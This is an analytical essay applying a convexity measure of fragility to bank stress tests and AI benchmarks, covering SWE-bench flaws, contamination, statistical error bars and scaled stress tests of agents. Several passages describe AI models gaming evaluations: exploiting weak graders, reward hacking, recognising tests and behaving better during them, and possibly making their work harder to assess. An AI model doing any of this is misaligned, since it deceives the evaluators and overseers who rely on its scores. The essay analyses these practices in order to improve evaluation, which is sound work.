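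In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyse a bank that doesn't know how its regulator will judge an investment. Keeping the regulator's model secret discourages gaming, but it can also discourage investments that would benefit society, because the bank fears failing the test. Under some conditions, the regulator does better by revealing the model.

In response to the claim about better models, Barr argues that banks will complain when a model overstates their losses but keep quiet when it understates them, which he calls a one-way ratchet. He says the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The board expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this and estimated that requirements would stay about the same overall.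 Barr doubts the offset will last because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses.

Two of Barr's more technical complaints affect Taleb's measure. He says the new mortgage model leaves out regional variation in losses and so captures fewer non-linear effects. If house prices fall 30 percent on average, they may fall 15 percent in some regions and 45 percent in others, and the worse-hit regions can raise total losses by more than the others reduce them. The new model of operational losses, such as those from fraud and lawsuits, would also no longer respond to the economy. Both changes could straighten the response curve and bring H closer to zero without making any bank safer.

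On February 4, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final scenarios and froze until 2027 the part of each bank's capital requirement that depends on the test, so that it could first consider comments on the models. The 2026 test therefore used mostly the old models and changed no bank's requirement. Banks couldn't have been sure of that on December 31, when their balance sheets were recorded.

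Barr was again the only dissenter when the board adopted its final rules in September 2026. Bao reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the larger loss will count. The two-year averaging will start in 2028, and the board expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements.

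The second market shock should make gaming a little harder, because a hedge against one shock may not help with the other. Averaging results over two years probably won't make it harder, because the total benefit of gaming stays the same. If a bank improves one year's result by a percentage point through window dressing, its requirement falls by half a point for two years instead of a full point for one.

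### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

There is direct evidence that some AI benchmark scores overstate ability. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-benchVerified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and developers soon began quoting their scores on it when announcing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it.

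Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model is given the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. To build the set, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500.

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

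In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one task, from the code checker Pylint, rejected any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem report. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the task description. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three.

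These are errors in the test itself, and they lower the scores of capable models whether or not developers game it. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so a model that failed only these would score about 84 percent, close to what the best models were already scoring.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers had got into the models' training data. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

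Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. A gain of that size is therefore weak evidence that models have become better programmers, though that doesn't prove that memory caused the gain, since older models may have solved some of the same tasks.

To find out how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact fix for a Django task. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI used a separate model to check for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so it's hard to tell how much the scores were inflated.

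A developer could easily train a model on the answers by accident, because the projects' code and release notes are public and widely discussed. This would raise the model's score without improving its programming ability, just as deliberate training on the answers would.

The errors and the contamination also make each other worse, because together they make some tasks measure memory more than skill. If a test requires the name `get_annotation`, a good programmer who chooses another name will fail, but a model that remembers the original fix will pass.

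OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it examined, but its evidence counts against its own model too. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Other ways to raise an AI score

A developer can also benefit from luck by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. If ten equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With 27 versions, the excess would be about 3 points. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer doesn't need to see them.

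Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), criticised this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4.

Developers can also train a model towards the form of a test. If a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, practice with that format may raise the model's score more than its knowledge. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a similar example involving style. When graders tend to prefer longer answers, training on their grades produces wordy models, even if users would rather have short answers.

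Exploiting the grader means getting credit for work that the model hasn't really done. Programming benchmarks often allow this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. Engineers judged that weak tests, which can let an incomplete fix pass, were the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent. A model that passes one of these tasks may still have done the work properly. But if a developer trains a model with tests like these, a half-finished fix can earn the same reward as a complete one.

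Evaluation awareness is a more general problem. A model that can detect a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with simple software that recognised the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions until it was over. The closest equivalent for a bank is window dressing, in which it reduces its risk for the reporting date. A supervisor can ask for a bank's accounts on a random date instead, but a model may recognise even an unannounced test from its contents.

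### Why effort moves towards what the test measures

Wang and Huang argue that some gaming is inevitable whenever an evaluation leaves something out. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers paid by results shift their effort towards tasks their employer can easily measure.

In the model, an AI agent's work has several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent has a limited amount of effort, and each further unit of effort on a quality improves it by less than the last. Wang and Huang also assume that the agent responds to the evaluation and acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. The weights are:

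measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the quality matters to the person the agent works for, and r is how much it counts in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the score, rather than that person's wishes, drives the agent's behaviour.

Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest weight relative to their true importance. If the agent gave one of them at least its ideal amount of effort, it would have to give every measured quality more than its ideal amount, and the total would exceed the agent's budget. So as long as every quality gets some effort, unmeasured qualities must get too little.

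Suppose a piece of work has two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, so that an equal split of effort is ideal. The evaluation measures only one of them. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the agent gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5, and puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured one. Compared with an equal split, the measured quality rises by 26 percent and the other falls by 37 percent. Total value falls by 5 percent, but anyone who looks only at the score will see a large improvement.

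The argument is sound under its assumptions, but they are stronger than they look, because the proof needs an evaluation that ignores some qualities completely. Wang and Huang say that it covers any evaluation that reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, but a single score that gave every quality its true weight would cause no distortion. They reply that one number must lose most of the information about quality, which is true but doesn't matter if the agent is maximising the right total. Real evaluations usually do ignore some qualities, so the conclusion is still plausible.

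They also propose an index for predicting where distortion will occur: the agent's weight on a quality divided by that quality's true weight. A value below 1 for a measured quality is supposed to mean that the agent gives it too little effort. But if r in the example falls to 0.9, the index for the measured quality is 0.95, and the agent still gives it 78 percent of its effort instead of the ideal 50. A cut-off at 1 is therefore misleading, and the index has to be compared with its values for the other qualities.

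A second result concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to test, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator who tests two qualities per tool would cover at most 36 percent of them with 10 tools and 4 percent with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that gaming gets worse without limit, but their proof shows only that coverage falls. As they partly acknowledge, many of the untested combinations may hardly matter, and others may improve along with the tested ones.

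They report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more and more tools to see whether the untested qualities of its work decline. They also propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which would be difficult if the agent could tell the two apart. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent might start putting effort into making its work harder to assess.

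Barr's prediction that banks would neglect their own risk management follows the same logic. The stress test doesn't measure how well a bank can spot dangers outside the scenario, so a bank that manages itself to suit the test has less reason to invest in that ability.

### Would private and refreshed tests be enough?

Test designers can improve the suite by keeping tasks private, replacing them often and auditing them for errors. OpenAI recommends protecting published test data with passwords and marking it with unique strings of text, so that developers can filter it out of their training data. It also recommends benchmarks like its own GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI admits this takes a lot of resources.

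New tasks reduce contamination. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, partly because its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

But OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and the audit then found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The agent-led review counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, but a score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes, so at least 56 must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory others.

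OpenAI could find these errors because it could read the tasks and the tests. If a benchmark's owner keeps everything secret, outsiders can't check it, and a developer with a bad score can't tell whether its model is at fault. The banks make the same complaint about the Federal Reserve. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tasks secret while they are in use and publish them when they are retired, but this requires a steady supply of new ones.

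Updating a test also helps only if the new version is hard to predict. The Federal Reserve writes a new scenario every year, but Barr argues that the new limits on the scenario's design make the test easier to game. Even a secret, error-free test suite that changed constantly would leave some qualities unmeasured.

### What a change of severity could expose

Varying the severity of a test can expose gaming that works at one level and fails at another. The hedge that covers share price falls of up to 60 percent, for example, would not prevent further losses if the price fell by 65 percent. Most of the other methods depend less clearly on severity.

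| Method | Would a change of severity expose it? |
|---|---|
| A hedge that just covers the published scenario | Yes, if the harsher level goes beyond the hedge |
| Memorised answers | Only if the stressor changes the right answer or makes it harder to recall |
| Training towards a test's format | Only if the stressor changes the format |
| Publishing the luckiest of many versions | No more than repeating the original test would |
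| Buying assets that the supervisor's model underrates | Usually not, because the same model produces every result |
| Window dressing | No, because every level uses the same balance sheet |
| Exploiting a weak grader | No, if the incomplete answer passes at every level |
| Recognising the test | No, if the model recognises it at every level |
| Neglecting unmeasured qualities | Only if the neglected quality is performance under that stressor |

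Whether memorisation helps a model therefore depends on the stressor. A model that has memorised a bug fix can still write it down when a tester makes a growing share of tool calls fail, but the memorised fix won't help if the tester changes the program so that it no longer works.

Gaming can also make a system look less fragile than it is. A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so its H is the average of the tasks' H values. A task that the model passes from memory at every level has an H of zero. If a fifth of the tasks are like this and the rest have an average H of −10 percentage points, the benchmark has an H of −8 points. Broken tasks that no model can pass have the same effect, because a constant failure also has an H of zero. A tester who gets a nearly flat response curve should read a sample of the answers before concluding that the system copes well with stress.

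## How could the measure be computed for an AI system?

Taleb and colleagues had to compute H from a model of each bank, but a tester can run an AI system itself on an existing benchmark and control how much goes wrong during the run.

Suppose a company wants to test an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses other software. The agent answers customers' questions by looking things up in a database, and the company worries about what will happen when the database is unreliable.

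### From a benchmark to a scaled test

The tester first needs a stressor whose amount can vary, such as the share of database calls that return an error. "Bad data" would be too vague, because it matters where the corruption enters. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted agents' information in four places and in three ways, and found that the place mattered more than the kind of corruption. Failing database calls and misleading instructions are therefore different stressors, and each needs its own H.

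The stressed tasks also have to remain possible. If the answer exists only in the database and every call fails, no agent can find it, so we can't learn anything about the tested agent from a score of zero.

The tasks must be the same at every stress level, since otherwise the curve mixes the effect of stress with differences between tasks. This mistake is easy to make when the stressor is task length. METR, a research organisation, plots agents' success rates against the time a human would need for each task, so different points on its curve come from different tasks. Some analysts have concluded from the curve's shape that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve can't support this conclusion.

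Suppose that an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of half the tasks, and a 10 percent chance in each hour of the others. It completes 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate is constant within each task, but across all tasks it seems to drop from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third. This happens because the safer tasks make up a growing share of the successes at longer lengths. To avoid this problem, Zhao proposes running the same task at two lengths.

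The tester should also keep everything else about the test constant. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy fell in all four, but the longer version also put longer lists in the prompt, and these lists accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models. In the database example, failed calls use up time, so an agent with a time limit faces two stressors unless the tester relaxes the limit.

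Next, the tester picks three evenly spaced levels of the stressor. The step between levels is one mean deviation, which the company can calculate from its own records. If 2, 6, 14 and 18 percent of calls failed in the last four weeks, the mean deviation is 6 points. Centering the levels on the worst week rather than an average one gives failure rates of 12, 18 and 24 percent.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and chance decides which calls fail, so the tester should run every task several times at each level and average the results. It also helps to give each call a random number from 1 to 100, keep that number at every level, and make the call fail if the number is no higher than the failure rate. A call that fails at 12 percent will then also fail at 18 and 24 percent, so chance accounts for less of the difference between levels.

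The tester computes H from the scores at the three levels, then repeats the test with a wider step, here at 6, 18 and 30 percent, to detect a collapse that begins beyond 24 percent.

H can also be computed for outcomes other than a success rate. *AgentPerturb* also found that agents that succeeded despite a disturbance could use substantially more computation, so a company that pays for computation might compute H for the cost per task, where a positive value would be the bad sign.

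### An invented example

Suppose two models have these success rates. All the numbers are invented.

| | Mild | Middle | Harsh | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0 |

For model A, H = (0.90 + 0.50)/2 − 0.82 = −0.12.

A benchmark run only at the middle level would rank A above B, 0.82 to 0.80. But if conditions during use are mild half the time and harsh the other half, B scores higher on average, 0.80 to 0.70.

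B can win without an even split. If every case is either mild or harsh, A stays ahead only while fewer than about 19 percent are harsh. If most cases are at the middle level and the rest are equally likely to be mild or harsh, A's average is 0.82 minus 0.12 times the share of cases away from the middle, so B overtakes A once that share passes one in six.

A buyer who knows how often each condition occurs can weight the three scores by those frequencies and doesn't need H. H is more useful to a buyer who knows that conditions will vary but not by how much.

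H is an average over tasks, so B's gentle decline could come from tasks that each fail abruptly, with 4 in every 100 failing at the middle level and another 4 at the harsh level. That may not matter to a company with thousands of customers, but it matters to a customer who depends on one of those tasks.

### How many tasks are enough?

Model A's H of −0.12 might be partly due to luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √[p(1 − p)/n]. The true score will usually lie within about two standard errors of the measured one.

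H combines three scores and gives the outer two half the weight of the middle one. If each level has its own n independent tasks, the standard error is

SE(H) = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₃(1 − p₃)]/(4n) + p₂(1 − p₂)/n}

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the scores at the mild, middle and harsh levels. For model A, the expression under the root is 0.2326/n.

With 500 tasks per level, the standard error is about 0.022 and a 95 percent confidence interval for H runs from −0.16 to −0.08, so A's curve almost certainly bends downward. With 50 tasks per level, the standard error is about 0.068 and the interval runs from −0.25 to +0.01, so the test is too small to show whether the curve bends downward. To distinguish a smaller bend, such as an H of −0.02, from zero, a tester would need more than 2,000 independent tasks per level if the scores were about as variable as A's.

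Reusing the same tasks at every level usually helps a lot, because a task that is hard at one level tends to be hard at the others, and this shared difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose the tester has only 50 tasks and A's results on them are as orderly as possible, so that a task that fails at one level also fails at every harsher one:

| Result | Number of tasks | Each task's H |
|---|---|---|
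| Passes at all three levels | 25 | 0 |
| Fails only at the harsh level | 16 | −0.5 |
| Passes only at the mild level | 4 | +0.5 |
| Fails at all three levels | 5 | 0 |

The average is still −0.12, but the standard error is now about 0.041 instead of 0.068. The interval runs from −0.20 to −0.04, so 50 tasks are enough to show a bend. Real results will be less orderly, and the standard error will usually be between 0.041 and 0.068. Reusing tasks would increase the standard error only in the unusual case where results at the two outer levels were similar to each other but only weakly related to results at the middle level.

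Repeating each task also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to each question, and finds that the second is usually larger when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models tested on separate sets of questions would have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's figures are for two models, but much the same reasoning applies to one model at two levels of stress.

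Repeating each question reduces the noise in a score only up to a point. In an example of Miller's where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions the test includes. Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour the tester is trying to measure.

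Ten runs of 50 tasks give less information than single runs of 500 tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. It estimates error by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. For a scaled test, the equivalent is to resample whole tasks, each with all its levels and runs.

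### A collapsed system can have a positive H

Even a precise H can mislead. Suppose a model scores 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05 at the three levels. Its H is (0.95 + 0.05)/2 − 0.20 = +0.30. H is positive because the model's score has already collapsed before the middle level, as happened with the cup tested beyond its breaking point.

Benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, which limits H. If a system gets worse as stress rises and scores m at the middle level, its H must lie between −m/2 and (1 − m)/2. H reaches the lower limit if the mild score is also m and the harsh score is 0, and the upper limit if the mild score is 1 and the harsh score is also m. A system that scores 0.20 at the middle level can't have an H below −0.10, however badly it does under harsh stress, whereas one that scores 0.82 can go down to −0.41. A ranking by H alone would therefore favor weak systems.

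Taleb and Douady partly allow for this, since they say that harm accelerates only until the object breaks. But they classify S-shaped response curves, which flatten at both ends, as "robust". That makes sense for an investor who can't lose more than the original stake, but much less for an AI system, because a benchmark score stops at zero while the damage to customers may keep growing.

The simplest protection is to publish all three scores next to H. A better one is to test more levels and compute H at every level except the first and last. If the model scores 0.97, 0.95, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.04 at five levels, the three values of H are about −0.37, +0.30 and +0.07. The change from a large negative value to a large positive one shows that the score collapsed between the second and third levels.

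### The sign can depend on the unit

Suppose a model scores 0.9 when a tester adds 100 irrelevant words to its prompts, 0.8 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of words by ten, the word counts are evenly spaced and H is zero.

On a linear scale, the midpoint between 100 and 10,000 words is 5,050. If the score keeps falling by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in length, it is about 0.73 at 5,050 words. H is then 0.80 − 0.73 = +0.07, so the same model now seems to benefit from variation.

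Changing from words to thousands of words would make no difference to the sign, but taking logarithms bends the axis. If f is the response on a (natural) logarithmic scale and g is the same response on a plain one, so that g(u) = f(log u), then

g″(u) = [f″(log u) − f′(log u)]/u²

Where the score is falling, f′ is negative, so subtracting it adds an upward bend.

METR's curve provides a real example. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with each additional half-life, which was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's early-2025 data. The model predicts success rates of 50, 25 and 12.5 percent for tasks of one, two and three hours, so H is about +0.06. For tasks of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours,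 evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, it predicts 84, 50 and 6 percent, so H is about −0.05. Ord has since replaced the constant rate with one that declines during a task, a conclusion that Zhao says the curve can't support. Their disagreement doesn't affect the arithmetic, which shows that the sign of H can depend on the scale used for task length.

Both values of H for the distracted model are correct, but they compare an even mix of 100 and 10,000 words with different steady lengths. The tester's choice of unit determines which steady length counts as the midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 1,000 words, where the model scores 0.80, the same as on the mix. On a plain word-count scale, it is 5,050 words, where the model scores 0.73.

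It matters less that the result depends on the unit when that unit matches what varies in use. If an office has a fixed amount of irrelevant text to divide among its prompts, the plain scale is right, because moving a word from one prompt to another leaves the total unchanged. If some users' documents are ten times as long as others', a logarithmic scale is more natural. Taleb and colleagues take the step from recorded variation, which helps keep the test close to real conditions. This doesn't settle the choice of scale, because a tester can calculate a mean deviation from either the numbers or their logarithms. A company with good records can avoid much of the problem by averaging the model's scores over the prompt lengths its customers actually use, since that average is the same in any unit.

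### The scoring rule can create a cliff

Many benchmarks give a task full marks or none, so a model can lose all the marks for slightly worse work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark reports how often a hidden, continuous score exceeds a threshold. The reported result can then jump even though the hidden score changes smoothly.

With a single task whose quality declines steadily, the pass mark alone can give H either sign:

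| Scoring rule | Mild | Middle | Harsh | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality itself | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pass if quality is above 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pass if quality is above 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

These jumps partly average out across a large benchmark, because different tasks cross the pass mark at different levels. They won't if most tasks are about equally difficult.

"Emergent abilities" are skills that seem to appear suddenly as developers build larger language models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came mainly from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with a probability of roughly p^L. For a five-digit answer, that is about 8 percent if p is 60 percent, and about 59 percent if p is 90 percent. When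 they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits or other pieces of text were wrong, its improvement with model size looked gradual instead of sudden. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Later work has shown that this can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two exam benchmarks during training and found that they still turned sharply upward at a certain point with continuous scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models that differed only in their random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters, good and bad, even with a continuous score.

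Partial credit can also mislead. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues' measure is only weakly related to exact matches, which are probably what people care about. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

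The dispute was about larger models, not harsher conditions, but the same scoring problem applies here, and it can make a system look less fragile as well as more fragile. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a stressor lowers the success rate per step evenly from 0.98 to 0.94 to 0.90. The chance of getting all ten right falls from 0.82 to 0.54 to 0.35. H is then about +0.04, so all-or-nothing scoring makes a linear decline in per-step success look slightly antifragile.

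The best scoring rule is the one that follows the harm most closely. If an agent is making payments, a nearly correct amount is still wrong, so a sharp drop in the score reflects a sharp rise in harm. If it is drafting reports that an employee will correct, partial credit is more realistic. When the harm is unclear, the tester should compute H under both rules and be suspicious of a bend that appears under only one.

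### CAFE and its "Jensen gap"

Researchers who apply Taleb's vocabulary to AI don't always measure the same thing. For example, *Preparing for Black Swans* (H. Jin, 2024) defines antifragility for systems that keep learning by how their regret grows as the environment becomes more changeable. Regret is the difference between the system's losses and those of the best choices in hindsight. Because regret is a harm, a concave curve is good, since each further bit of change adds less regret than the last.

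H differs more from the measure in CAFE, a framework from the Spanish bank Santander. De la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez (2026) used CAFE in *When Stress Becomes Signal* to test teams of language models on assessing the risks of financial institutions. They wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten stressed versions of each by adding random amounts of contradictory evidence, extra material, ambiguous wording and outdated figures.

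They compared five arrangements: a single agent, a group of specialists, a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, a debate with a controller that could demand a stricter answer, and an ensemble of three independent analysts whose answers another agent combined. An automatic judge scored each answer for coherence, new but well-founded inferences, handling of contradictions and preservation of structure. Average quality fell by about a third in every arrangement, with the smallest drop for the single agent (31.8 percent) and the largest for the ensemble (35.4 percent).

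Yet all five had a positive "Jensen gap", between 0.078 and 0.098, which de la Chica and colleagues call "antifragility-compatible". They say clearly that the CAFE gap does not mean that variation helps, whereas a positive Jensen effect on performance would mean this in most of Taleb's work.

They first fit an equation that predicts the judge's scores from the amounts of the four stressors. They then use each answer's scores to estimate the amounts of stress that would best explain them, while keeping the estimates fairly close to the real amounts. The gap is the variance of the estimated amounts minus the variance of the real ones. If two prompts had stress levels of 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimates were 0.3 and 0.7, the variance would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 and the gap would be +0.03. Both answers might still be much worse than the answer to a clean prompt.

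A positive gap therefore doesn't show that a team gains from stress, or even that its losses slow down. The ensemble had both the largest gap and the largest fall in quality. De la Chica and colleagues hypothesize that the extra spread contains patterns a future system could learn from, but they haven't built such a system.

The spread could also be partly noise. On average, the equations explain less than half of the variation in the judge's scores, and random differences between scores could carry over into the reconstructed stress. To check this, one could simulate scores for a team that doesn't widen the spread, add a realistic amount of noise, and see whether the method still produces a positive gap.

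The same data could provide an estimate of H. The fitted equations include a squared term for each stressor. If the other three stressors stay at the middle of their range, H for that stressor is αd², where α is the coefficient of the squared term and d is the step. A negative α would mean that quality falls faster as that stressor increases. The published fall of about a third can't show this, because it comes from comparing only clean prompts with stressed ones, and detecting a curve takes at least three points.

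## Do step-by-step harder tasks reveal brittleness that benchmark scores miss?

A scaled test costs several times as much as an ordinary benchmark, so a buyer should learn something from it that the benchmark doesn't show. That would happen if systems with similar ordinary scores diverged or changed rank as severity rose, by more than chance could explain, and if those that did worse under stress later failed more often in use. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give fairly good evidence that such systems diverge. Nobody seems to have tested whether the gap predicts failures in use.

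### Rewording tasks in three steps

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents at three levels of rewording. Two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, attempted 20 small office tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight or closing a support ticket, and a program checked whether the booking or ticket ended up in the right state. Gupta reworded the tasks lightly and then more heavily, and also made some tool calls fail in half of the runs. The experiments took 1,280 episodes, each a single attempt at one task. The main comparison used 960 of these, or 160 for each model at each level.

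| Success rate (percent) | Original wording | Light rewording | Medium rewording | H (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9 | 88.1 | 88.1 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 87.5 | 88.8 | +4.4 |

The two models have the same H, which is positive only because heavier rewording lowered performance no further than light rewording did. A tester who had tried only the light rewording would have learned just as much.

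Gemini has three more successes than GPT-4o on the original wording and one fewer at the medium level. With 160 episodes each, two equally good models would often differ by five or six successes, so this change in order could easily be due to chance. If the episodes are independent, H has a standard error of about 3 points, so even its sign is uncertain.

Gupta also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Reflexion adds a step where the agent reviews its own failures. With Gemini, ReAct fell from 97.5 to 90.0 percent and Reflexion from 96.3 to 86.3. Gupta concludes that simpler agents handle stress better. That may be true, but the gap between the two designs at the medium level is three episodes out of 80.

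The levels also mix different stressors instead of increasing one. Light rewording replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. Medium rewording adds irrelevant details, corrections partway through and full paraphrases. If success had dropped sharply at the medium level, it would have been unclear whether the agents were near a breaking point or just bad at handling corrections. A cleaner test would add one irrelevant sentence, then two, then three.

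Gupta also gives 96.88 percent as Gemini's success rate on the original wording both for all runs, half of which had injected faults, and for only the runs without faults. These figures can't both be right if the faults lowered success, as Gupta reports they did.

Gupta advises developers whose system scores 90 percent on a benchmark to expect 70 to 80 percent in real use. The experiment has no data from real use, so this is a guess.

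### Raising the failure rate

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a proper scaled test. They tested three models on the same 161 tasks, which involve operating simulated services, with faults in 0, 20, 40 and then 60 percent of the calls to those services. Each fault was a "too many requests" message, a server error or a delay of a few seconds. The mix of faults stayed the same at every level, so only their frequency changed.

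Each model attempted every task three times. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once hardly changed as faults became more common, but the share that it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points.

Two of the models performed almost equally well without faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 55.9 percent of the tasks all three times, and GLM-5-Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed 57.1 percent. Gemini had the slightly higher average score, 76.6 to 73.8. At the highest fault rate, Gemini's pass rate had fallen nearly twice as much as GLM's. If Gemini's loss was the 24 points that Ye and colleagues report as the largest, it ended at about 32 percent and GLM at roughly 44. With 161 tasks, a gap of that size is probably not due to chance. A buyer with an unreliable database who relied on the average score would choose the wrong model.

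Ye and colleagues conclude that faults damage consistency far more than peak ability. Some of this difference comes from how the two are calculated. If a model has a 90 percent chance of passing a task on each attempt, it passes all three attempts 73 percent of the time and at least one of them 99.9 percent of the time. If faults lower the chance to 80 percent, those figures become 51 and 99.2 percent. A modest loss of ability therefore lowers the measure of consistency by about 22 points and the measure of peak ability by less than one.

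The scoring rule adds to the effect. Part of each task's score is for recovering from faults, and an agent that encounters no faults gets full marks for that part. An agent that finishes the job under stress but never gets one of the faulty tools to work loses marks, and may fall below the pass mark of 0.75.

The faults were also fairly easy to overcome, because each call failed independently. At the highest level, about 42 percent of calls returned an error and another 18 percent were slow. An agent that tries a call four times will get four errors only about 3 percent of the time. A real outage lasts for minutes or hours, and retrying during it doesn't help.

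The results don't show whether losses accelerate. The gap between the generous and the strict measure widened at every step for every model, but a straight-line decline in the strict measure would also widen it. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) made 0, 10 and 30 percent of tool calls fail and found a larger effect at 30 percent, but a straight-line decline would produce that result too, because the step from 10 to 30 percent is twice as large as the step from 0 to 10.

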